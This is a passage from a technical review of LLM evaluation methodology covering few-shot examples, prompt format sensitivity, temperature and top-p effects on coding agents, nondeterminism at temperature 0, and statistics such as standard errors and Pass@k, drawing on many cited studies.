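The study shows that examples can badly hurt a capable post-trained model's performance on an easy task. But five models on one dataset are too little evidence for the four general types of model behaviour that Dwivedi and Soni propose.

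Examples helped more in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which gave six models zero, four or twelve examples and asked them to sort 300 patient messages into four levels of urgency, from self-care to emergency.

| Model | 0 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.374 | 0.422 | **0.475** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.351 | **0.464** |
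| Qwen3-8B | 0.385 | **0.444** | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.362 | 0.332 | **0.404** |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.350 | 0.342 | **0.370** |
| Mistral-7B | 0.260 | 0.246 | **0.286** |

All six models scored highest with examples, although four scored lower with four examples than with none. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.05 to 0.06 on either side of most scores, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

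Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on news articles collapsed with eight examples, while its score on patient messages was highest with twelve. The best number of examples therefore depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

Examples may have helped more with patient messages partly because the categories depend on a convention. Most people can tell a sports article from a business article without examples, but whether a worsening pain needs "urgent review" or a "scheduled visit" depends on the guideline. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the guideline, chose a different label from the human reviewers for 38% of the messages. But Zhou and Li chose clear cases as examples, which don't show where the boundaries between categories lie, and "urgent review" remained the hardest category for the best models.

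These studies don't settle whether examples help models that reason at length before they answer. Zhou and Li tested only one model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and it gained just 0.02. Li and colleagues tested two such models, which were among the most sensitive to changes in the examples. But every prompt had at least eight examples, so there is no zero-shot score to compare with.

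### Wording and layout

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, kept the questions fixed and changed only the instructions about how to answer. The five layouts asked for a bare answer, a JSON object, lines of named fields, the same lines between two markers, or some reasoning followed by an answer. Four post-trained models answered 200 questions from each of seven tasks, five times per layout. For each model and task, Mehta took the gap between the best and worst layout:

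$$\text{FSI} = \max_f A_f - \min_f A_f,$$

where $A_f$ is the accuracy with layout $f$. A second measure does the same for the share of answers that the scoring program could read.

| Model | Average gap in accuracy (points) | Average gap in readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Most of the variation came from answers the parser could not read. When the prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its answers with the marker that opens a code block. The parser could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's answers, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. A more tolerant parser might have recovered many of the others.

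The study also limited answers to 24 tokens, so a model that followed the instruction to reason first could easily run out of space before answering. The large gaps therefore reflect the combination of model, layout, parser and token limit, not a 76-point drop in Phi-4's knowledge when the prompt mentions JSON. An evaluator who tested only one layout could easily mistake such an effect for a difference in knowledge.

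Solved examples seem to make models less sensitive to small changes in wording. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. They used five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In one case, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched a model from the right option to a wrong one.

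Their measure looks inside the prediction instead of counting changed answers. It splits the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, such as "lay" and "eggs" together. For each important combination, it compares the contribution $I$ under one template with the contribution $I'$ under another:

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}.$$

The result is 0 if the contribution stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. The models' averages over combinations, questions and pairs of templates ranged from 1.27 to 1.75.

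For most models, this sensitivity fell most between zero examples and one, and further examples reduced it less. Base models were more sensitive than their post-trained versions, and small models were more sensitive than large ones. Similar patterns appeared on open-ended questions, where the changes included paraphrased and reordered instructions.

The measure correlates with how consistently a model gives the same answer, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important contributions changed a great deal. The results therefore support using at least one example when a prompt's wording is arbitrary, but they don't show how many points of variation the example removes. An example also can't make a difficult format easy, as Qwen's JSON failures in ASAP showed.

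### Copying the examples' answers

Models sometimes reuse the content of an example when they should only follow its form. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) reports this from preliminary tests for a benchmark of 190 questions about simulated physics data. Each prompt shows example measurements, nearly always three, with their correct answers, followed by a new measurement to analyse. Some models returned an answer from one of the examples.

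The scoring rule gives partial credit for being close:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\gamma^2}{(x - x_0)^2 + \gamma^2},$$

where $x$ is the model's answer, $x_0$ is the true value and $\gamma$ is a typical measurement error. In one question the examples have energies of 2.71, 15.98 and 8.01 electronvolts, and $\gamma$ is 0.003. If the true answer to the new question were also 8.01, a model that copied the last example would score 1. If the true answer were 8.02, copying would score about 0.08. Wong and colleagues made sure that the test answers didn't overlap with the example answers, so copying earns next to nothing.

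An MMLU evaluator can't tell from an answer whether the model copied it from an example, because the same four letters appear in the examples and the test questions. A model that always copied the last example's letter would be right about a quarter of the time, and its wrong answers would look like ordinary mistakes.

Wong and colleagues couldn't test how the number of examples affects copying. The examples take up around 100,000 tokens, so adding more would have meant cutting the resolution of the data or making the prompts much longer.

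Examples can also serve as test cases for code, a use that a multiple-choice test doesn't offer. In one setup, a model wrote Python code to analyse the data, ran it on the example measurements and compared the results with the known answers before working on the new case. The best average score rose from 0.34 when models answered directly to 0.46 when they could write code, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking against the examples.

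### What a current model report does

In November 2026, Cai, Chen and colleagues compared the base model 801-30B-A3B with six other base models on 13 tests (*No Second Run*, 2026). They used no examples on 11 of the tests, three on BIG-Bench Hard, and five on AGIEval-EN, a collection of English-language exam questions.

The MMLU protocol used examples because base models don't follow instructions, but newer base models often see a lot of question-and-answer text in pretraining. In one late stage of 801-30B-A3B's training, such text made up 32% of the mixture, and the last stage included examples of instruction-following.

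A zero-shot test may therefore favour base models with this kind of training. The table compares four of the seven on two zero-shot tests and the two tests with examples. MMLU-Redux is a version of MMLU with human-reviewed questions.

| Base model | MMLU-Pro, 0 examples (%) | MMLU-Redux, 0 examples (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, 3 examples (%) | AGIEval-EN, 5 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B | 68.38 | 83.14 | 81.23 | 58.98 |
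| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 69.13 | 83.74 | 77.59 | 58.93 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B | 49.56 | 73.44 | 76.07 | 60.49 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.15 | 62.26 | 80.33 | 62.59 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is more than 20 points behind 801-30B-A3B on both zero-shot tests. On the few-shot tests, it is less than one point behind on BIG-Bench Hard and ahead on AGIEval-EN. After both models get the same fine-tuning, the gap on MMLU-Pro shrinks from 23 points to 2.6. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B-A3B could probably answer many of the questions, but didn't give the answers in the expected form without examples. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the four tests also measure different skills. Running MMLU-Pro with and without examples on all the models would show how much of the gap comes from the lack of examples.

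Because Gemma-4-26B-A4B followed instructions poorly, Cai and colleagues tried several prompts and scoring protocols on it and reported its best score on each test. They did not do this for the other six models. Taking the best of several attempts raises a score, partly through luck, yet Gemma still had the lowest average of the seven, at 55.73%. The gap between Gemma and the others might be larger if all the models had been treated equally.

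While training their own model, they used this approach for every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. They ran several protocols, with and without examples, and kept the highest score on each test. One test was HumanEval, in which the model writes a Python function and a program runs it against unit tests. The protocol that gave the highest HumanEval score changed during training, so a single fixed prompt could have made progress look faster or slower than it was.

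### Which findings extend to actions

HumanEval is the closest that these studies of shot counts and prompts come to testing actions, because a program runs what the model wrote. Li and colleagues leave code generation to future work, and Mehta warns that code and tool use may behave differently. Most of the direct evidence on actions comes from the agent tests in the previous section:

| Decision | Evidence from actions | What is missing |
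|---|---|---|
| Which examples | A second set of reference steps changed ASAP's scores only slightly | Both sets came from the tested tasks |
| Order | None in the studies here | Any test that rearranges whole solved examples |
| Number | Reference steps raised scores in ASAP, and so did one solved trajectory in AppWorld | A comparison across many counts |
| Wording and layout | In ASAP, the log format mattered more than the reference steps | Post-trained models |

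An evaluator can reorder whole examples but can't freely reorder the steps within a trajectory, because each command depends on the output of the one before.

It is hard to predict how much the order of solved trajectories would affect scores. A solved trajectory resembles a worked maths solution more than a labelled news article, which suggests a small effect. But trajectories are long, and Gupta and colleagues placed their snippets at the end of the prompt because recent text tends to influence models more. An evaluator could measure the effect by swapping two solved trajectories and running the same tasks again.

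Copying from the examples may be easier to spot in actions than in answer letters. If a solved example opens `/work/app/pyproject.toml` and the model tries to open the same path in a project that doesn't have it, the shell returns an error. An evaluator can test for copying by giving the example project file names that don't exist in the tested one and counting how often the model tries to open them.

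## Temperature and top-p

Temperature and top-p are the two most common settings for controlling how a model chooses each token. They don't affect a letter-scored MMLU result, but they can reduce the share of tasks a coding agent solves from a third to none.

### The formulas

Before a model's output becomes probabilities, each token $i$ has a raw score $z_i$, its logit. Sampling at temperature $T$ draws token $i$ with probability

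$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability at temperature 1. The form on the right is easier to use by hand: raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and divide by the total.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 we square each probability, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divide by their total, 0.46, to get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2 we take square roots instead (0.775, 0.548 and 0.316), and dividing by their total gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Raising the temperature therefore shifts probability from the most likely token to the others.

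The formula is undefined at temperature 0 because it divides by zero. But as $T$ approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, so programs treat temperature 0 as greedy decoding.

Top-p sorts the tokens from most to least probable, $P_{(1)} \ge P_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and keeps the first $k$, where

$$k = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} P_{(i)} \ge p\Big\}.$$

It then rescales the survivors so that they add up to 1. With top-p 0.9 applied after temperature, the example works out like this:

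| Temperature | After temperature | Tokens kept | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 2 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 2 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 3 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 |

At temperature 2 the first two tokens reach only 0.81, so the third one survives as well.

The order of temperature and top-p affects which tokens can be sampled. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, applies top-p first by default. Applying top-p first at temperature 2 leaves two tokens, with probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41, so the third token has no chance of being sampled instead of a 19% chance. Two evaluators who both report "temperature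 2, top-p 0.9" may therefore have run different tests.

### Why letter scores stay the same and written answers change

Letter scoring records whichever of the four letters is most probable. Temperature doesn't change the result because it raises the probabilities to a positive power and rescales them, which can narrow or widen the gaps between letters but can't change their order. Top-p doesn't matter either, because the evaluator reads the probabilities before top-p removes any tokens.

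Suppose the three tokens in the example are the letters A, B and C, and the model has to write one. Letter scoring always records A. If A is correct, a sampled answer is right 78% of the time at temperature 0.5, 60% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 2. If B is correct, letter scoring is always wrong, but a sampled answer is right 20%, 30% and 33% of the time at the same temperatures.

Letter scoring counts the questions on which the model gives the right option the highest probability. If the letter is instead sampled at temperature 1, the expected score on each question is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Sampling therefore lowers the score of a model that usually ranks the right option first, although it gains a few points on questions where the model's first choice is wrong.

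### How small errors add up over a run

If each step has a chance $q$ of producing a malformed action, one that the parser can't read, the chance that a run of $n$ steps contains none is

$$(1 - q)^n.$$

If the chance $q$ of an error at each step is 1%, about 74% of 30-step runs are error-free. If $q$ is 5%, that share falls to about 21%. Some coding tests allow 250 steps, and at that length a $q$ of 1% leaves 8% of runs error-free.

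The chance of an error in a step builds up over its tokens in the same way. If a command has 40 tokens and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, about 4% of commands contain an error.

The formula treats steps as independent and does not model what happens after an error. Many scaffolds return an error message and let the model try again, so a run with one malformed action can still succeed. But the malformed text usually stays in the prompt, where it may make another mistake more likely.

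Temperature can raise the error rate very quickly because a real vocabulary has far more than three tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally. At temperature 1, top-p 0.9 keeps only the right token. At temperature 1.5 the right token's probability falls to 32%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 3%. Each wrong token is still very unlikely, but there are 100,000 of them. At temperature 2, top-p 0.9 helps little because it must keep about 90,000 tokens to cover 90% of the probability.

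Real probabilities aren't spread this evenly. Even so, Roush and colleagues found that when ten models wrote long texts, the median number of tokens kept by top-p 0.9 rose from 2 at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2.

### Coding agents at high temperatures

Roush and colleagues also tested the effect on agents. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a post-trained model, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a limit of 250 steps per task. They tested seven sampling rules at three temperatures, always applying temperature first.

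| Rule | Which tokens it keeps | Solved at 1 (%) | Solved at 1.5 (%) | Solved at 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | All | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k 50 | The 50 most probable | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9 | Those that together cover 90% | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-H 0.4 | As many as a limit on the set's entropy (its spread) allows | 33 | 25 | 0 |
| Min-p 0.1 | Those with at least a tenth of the leader's probability | 35 | 50 | 16 |
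| P-less | Those at least as probable as two random draws matching | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Top-nσ 1 | Those with a logit within one standard deviation of the highest | 36 | 45 | 51 |

At temperature 1 the rules score within four points of one another, and none of the differences from top-p is statistically significant. At 1.5 top-p solves one task, and at 2 it solves none. Top-nσ doesn't collapse, because temperature divides every logit and their standard deviation by the same number, so the rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

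The agents failed because they formatted commands incorrectly. At temperature 1.5, top-k agents produced an average of 15 malformed actions per run and top-p agents 6.6, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. At temperature 2, the scaffold ended the runs of agents using top-p, top-k, top-H or pure sampling after three to nine steps, when they had barely started working on the bug.

A further test by Roush and colleagues supports this explanation. They changed top-nσ so that it always kept at least two tokens, which reduced repetition in long stories but hurt the coding agents. Malformed actions rose from 0.04 to 1.4 per run at temperature 1.5 and from 0.06 to 9.6 at temperature 2, where the share of solved tasks fell to 22%. The middle of a file path often has only one good next token, whereas a story can nearly always continue with at least two good words.

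The collapse of top-p is well established for this family of models. On 100 new tasks at temperature 2, top-p again solved none with the 9B, 27B and 35B versions of Qwen3.5, while top-nσ solved 46%, 62% and 53%. Roush and colleagues also stress that whenever only one of the two rules solved a task, it was top-nσ, but at temperature 2 this follows from top-p solving none.

In the table, a higher temperature also seems to help agents that use a careful sampling rule, though not reliably. Scores rose from 33% at temperature 1 to 50% at temperature 2 with p-less, and from 36% to 51% with top-nσ. One reason may be that agents using these rules submitted a patch in 92–100% of runs at the higher temperatures, but in only 71–86% at temperature 1, where some ran out of steps. On the new tasks, however, Qwen3.5-9B with top-nσ solved 46% at both temperatures, and on a set of 50 tasks the 35B version's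 score fell from 68% to 58%.

Google's Gemma-4-31B was an exception, solving between 49% and 55% of the tasks under every rule at temperature 1.5. When Gemma wrote long texts at that temperature, top-p kept a median of one token, compared with 28,000 or more for three other models, including Qwen3.5-27B. Roush and colleagues suspect that Gemma's cap on its logits keeps its probabilities concentrated, but they didn't test the cap separately.

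Evaluators rarely run agents at temperature 1.5 or 2, so the temperature 1 column is the most useful for ordinary tests. At that temperature the choice of rule barely matters, though 100 tasks may be too few to reveal a small difference. The agent experiment didn't include any temperature below 1.

### Problems at temperature 0

Low temperatures help keep a command in the right format, but greedy decoding can lower accuracy and leave a model repeating itself. Roush and colleagues gave 123 competition maths problems to six reasoning models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. With top-p 0.95, the models solved 42.4% at temperature 0.6, 37.5% at temperature 1 and 27.4% at temperature 1.3, compared with 30.6% under greedy decoding. On this test and a similar one, between 50% and 61% of the greedy solutions ended with the model repeating itself until it ran out of space.

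A model that always takes the most probable token cannot leave a loop once the loop is the most probable continuation. Agents can get stuck this way too, repeating the same command.

Greedy decoding can also make a weak preference look like a fixed habit. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. For each combination of model, game and opponent, they measured the share of decisions at which the model's action stayed the same whatever its situation, such as which card it held. They ran everything at temperature 0 and then again at 0.2.

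| Measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations where the action never varied | 16 of 46 | 5 of 50 |
| Share of unresponsive decisions, OLMo in Kuhn poker | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of unresponsive decisions, OLMo in Leduc poker | 0.63–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Error in stated beliefs about the opponent's hidden cards or pieces | 0.250–0.288 | 0.252–0.298 |

The models' stated beliefs were about equally far from the correct ones at both temperatures. But after a tiny change in temperature, OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from completely ignoring its situation in Kuhn poker to never ignoring it.

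OLMo's actions probably did not start to depend on its cards. Kingston and colleagues count a group of decisions as unresponsive only if the model takes the same action in all of them, so a single random deviation is enough to make the group count as responsive. Suppose a model gives "bet" a probability of 0.7 and "pass" 0.3, whatever card it holds. At temperature 0 it always bets. At temperature 0.2, each probability is raised to the fifth power and rescaled, so the model passes about 1.4% of the time. It would then count as responsive, although its card still has no effect on its choice. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it would pass only about 17 times in a million.

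The comparison is therefore better evidence that a score can depend on temperature than that the models play more sensibly at 0.2. Kingston and colleagues recommend checking a result at a second temperature before treating it as a property of the model. This check takes little extra work and would have caught the problem.

### Lower temperatures and longer conversations

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that lowering the temperature makes a model's results more consistent in a single exchange, but mostly fails to do so over several turns. They took complete instructions from existing tests, for tasks such as writing code or API calls, and split each one into pieces. GPT-4o-mini, simulating the user, then revealed at most one piece per turn.

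For each instruction they ran repeated simulations, scored each from 0 to 100, and measured unreliability as

$$U = \text{90th percentile} - \text{10th percentile}.$$

On a task that a model either passes or fails, an average $U$ of 30 means roughly that three instructions in ten sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The table gives the average $U$ at three temperatures for the model under test:

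| Condition | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | at 0.5 | at 0 | GPT-4o at 1 | at 0.5 | at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| In pieces, simulated user at 1 | 49.8 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 31.8 |
| In pieces, simulated user at 0 | 38.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 29.7 |

When the model received the whole instruction at once, setting its temperature to 0 cut unreliability by more than half for GPT-4o-mini and by about 84% for GPT-4o. When the instruction came in pieces from a user at temperature 1, setting the model's temperature to 0 did not reduce unreliability for GPT-4o-mini and reduced it only slightly for GPT-4o. Even with both the model and the user at temperature 0, unreliability stayed around 30.

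Laban and colleagues attribute this to a cascade. A one-token difference in an early turn changes the reply, which changes the next message, and the conversations drift apart. An agent run has the same structure, since each command's output becomes part of the next prompt. It may drift less, however, because a file system returns the same listing to the same command, while a simulated user can phrase the same fact in several ways.

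### Does temperature 0 make results repeatable?

Results at temperature 0 are unreliable because the probabilities shift slightly from one request to the next. Without these shifts, greedy decoding would always give the same output, since it involves no random draw.

Identical requests to a model can give different results partly because of rounding. Computers store most decimals approximately, so the order of an addition can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.6 + 0.3) + 0.1 is 0.9999999999999999, while 0.6 + (0.3 + 0.1) is exactly 1. Companies that host models process many users' requests together in batches, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that the other requests in a batch can affect the numbers computed for a given request. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs. In the paper, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the one-letter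 prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks of identical requests.

Such shifts are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens have probabilities of 0.4501 and 0.4499, a shift of 0.0002 can swap them, and greedy decoding then writes a different token. After that, the texts can diverge completely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation across several GPUs, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Long answers are more likely to diverge than short ones because they contain more tokens.

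*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0. OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Temperature 0 therefore removes most, but not all, of the variation in wording.

Differences in wording between runs don't always change the score, and an overall score can stay the same while scores on individual items rise and fall. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 requirements. The model's success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, cites earlier measurements in which accuracy varied by a few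 points across repeated runs at fixed settings, with the most variation in reasoning models.

Letter scoring on a hosted model isn't perfectly repeatable either. The chosen letter can change between runs, but only when two letters are nearly tied, and the change can't affect later tokens because there are none.

Agent results also vary because the environment changes, which no decoding setting can prevent. A command may print the time, a website may change, and a search may return new results. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs seven agent tests through one scaffold, has an offline mode that replaces live web access with saved copies. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model named ROME, reports discarding training tasks with unstable environments, such as those that depend on outside services with rate limits.

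### Choosing a setting

Published evaluations differ widely in the settings they use:

| Evaluation | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP (*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*) | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| UniACE (Zhu and colleagues) | 0 | No effect at 0 |
| APTBench (Qin and colleagues) | Greedy | No effect |
| Multi-turn conversations, main experiment (Laban and colleagues) | 1 | Not stated |
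| Hidden-information games (Kingston and colleagues) | 0, repeated at 0.2 | Not stated |

ASAP's settings are fairly mild. Temperature 0.7 changes the example probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The first two add up to just under the top-p threshold of 0.95, so top-p keeps all three tokens and only the temperature changes the probabilities. ASAP needs some randomness because it reports Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is of little use if every attempt is nearly the same.

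Greedy decoding takes little compute and reduces variation. Zhu and colleagues give this reason for using it in UniACE, and the single-exchange results from Laban and colleagues support it. Greedy decoding also protects exact formats, because a low-probability token can never enter a command. However, it can produce loops and artificial habits, as in the maths and poker results.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose the model gives token X a probability of 0.6 and token Y 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding picks X and produces a text with a probability of at most 0.30, although the best text that starts with Y has a probability of 0.36.

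An evaluator could instead run each model at the settings its developer recommends. People mostly use models that way, so the score measures the product they get. Laban and colleagues similarly ask developers to make models reliable at the default temperature of 1. Some models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature at all. But a developer can search for the settings that do best on a well-known test, so a gap between two models may come partly from how hard each developer searched.

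ASAP and UniACE both use one setting for all models, which removes that advantage and makes the comparison easier to describe. But the same setting affects models differently. On sets of 50 tasks, Qwen3.5-27B with top-p solved 66% at temperature 1 and 30% at 1.5, while Gemma-4-31B still solved about half at 1.5. An evaluator who fixed the temperature at 1.5 would rank Gemma well ahead, mostly because of how the two models respond to high temperature.

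Using the same setting for every model may not be possible. UniACE's models include GPT-5-mini, which can't have run at temperature 0 like the others if OpenAI restricts it the same way as GPT-5.

A shared temperature between 0 and 1 seems the best default for comparing agents. A second run at each developer's recommended settings would show whether the ranking depends on that choice. Base models often have no recommended settings, so their second run can use a different shared temperature.

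A reader needs more than the temperature to reproduce the test. Roush and colleagues recommend publishing the full sampling configuration and the order of its steps. It would also help to publish the number of malformed actions per run. If a model scores 1% with 6.6 malformed actions per run, the evaluator should try a lower temperature before concluding that the model can't fix bugs.

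## Repeated runs and the size of a real difference

When an evaluator runs the same agent twice on the same 500 tasks, the two scores often differ by a point or two. Two different models can also differ by that much, so the evaluator needs to know how large a gap must be to count as evidence that one model is better.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A test contains only some of the questions or tasks its makers could have written, and a model may happen to do better on those than it would on others. Scores also depend on the prompt. In experiments by Li and colleagues, changing the set or order of in-context examples moved scores by about two points. Even with the same test and prompt, results can vary between runs because of token sampling, rounding on the server or changes in the environment.

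Each kind of repetition reveals only some of these effects:

| What the evaluator repeats | What the spread of scores reflects |
|---|---|
| The same prompts on the same items | Randomness within a run |
| The same items with new examples, orders or reference prefixes | The prompt, plus randomness within a run |
| The same prompt format on new items of the same kind | The choice of items, plus randomness within a run |
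| The whole test on a newly trained copy of the model | Luck in training, plus randomness within a run |

An evaluator learns almost nothing from repeating a letter-scored MMLU run, but the score still depends on which questions were chosen. The evaluator can estimate the size of this effect from how much the results vary across the existing questions, without writing new ones.

### The standard error of one run

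Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a very large imaginary pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. For a share $s$ of right answers on $n$ questions, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

A model that scores 70% on 14,079 MMLU questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 14{,}079} \approx 0.0039$, or 0.4 percentage points. An agent that solves 35% of 500 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65 / 500} \approx 0.021$, or 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 69.2% to 70.8% for the MMLU score and from 30.8% to 39.2% for the agent.

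The formula assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Many SWE-bench Verified tasks also come from the same software projects, so 2.1 points is probably too small for drawing conclusions about other projects.

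In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a benchmark's exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. Miller's formula suits generalized accuracy, but its interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because the questions are fixed. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

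### Solved at least once and solved every time

Evaluators who run each task several times often report Pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent solves a task in two of eight runs. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only failures, so Pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. In general, for $c$ successes in $n$ runs,

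$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the evaluator averages this over all tasks.

Computing $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$ directly from the success rate of 0.25 is a method that gives results that are too low on average. For example, if an agent solves a task half the time, its true Pass@2 is 0.75. In two runs, it gets zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The direct method then gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625, while the formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75.

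*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends also reporting the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, and estimates it as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For the agent with two successes in eight runs, the estimate is 0 at $k = 4$.

The two measures can give very different results for models with the same average. Suppose one model solves the same quarter of the tasks on every run, while another has a 25% chance of solving each task on each run. Both score 25% at Pass@1. At Pass@8, the first still scores 25% and the second scores about 90%. The first solves 25% of the tasks in all eight runs, and the second solves almost none in all eight.

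Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep one that works, as a programmer with a good set of tests can. It is less useful for an agent that makes payments unattended, which needs to succeed every time.

### ASAP's eight runs

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* ran six base models eight times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using ASAP's log format and reference prefixes with the SWE-agent scaffold. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

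| Base model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@2 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Tasks solved in all eight runs | Average successes in eight runs, on tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 46.51 | 59.40 | 82 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 42.82 | 56.20 | 67 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 30.61 | 46.60 | 16 | 3.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 24.46 | 41.40 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 12.32 | 24.20 | 0 | 2.4 |
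| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 11.84 | 23.00 | 0 | 2.5 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B's score more than tripled from Pass@1 to Pass@8, but there was no task it solved in all eight runs. MiMo-V2.5's score rose from 37.70% to 59.40%, and it solved 82 tasks in every run. GLM-4.5's Pass@8 is higher than MiMo's Pass@1, so a report that compared those two scores without stating $k$ would rank the much weaker model higher.

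Post-trained models are inconsistent too. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Mistral's coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the same tasks in a single attempt (Pass@1) and 76.2% at least once in five attempts (Pass@5), but only 49.1% in all five.

ASAP's figures also show how much of the uncertainty comes from randomness within a run. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, its Pass@2 on that task is $1 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$. Subtracting its Pass@1, which is $p$, leaves $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt. For MiMo, this variance averages 46.51% − 37.70%, or 0.088, over all tasks. Dividing by 500 tasks and taking the square root gives a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.3 points in MiMo's score.

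Averaging eight runs reduces that figure to about 0.5 points, which is good enough for most comparisons on these 500 tasks. The error in estimating performance on similar tasks in general falls only from 2.2 points with one run to 1.8 with eight. Most of that error comes from differences between tasks, which more runs can't reduce, since MiMo solved 82 tasks in every run and 203 in none.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeats one coding task 52 times in each setup. This measures an agent's consistency on that task very well but gives no information about other tasks.

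### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, a hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels in the difference. Here are made-up results for 500 tasks, with one run per model:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | 130 | 45 |
| **A fails** | 60 | 265 |

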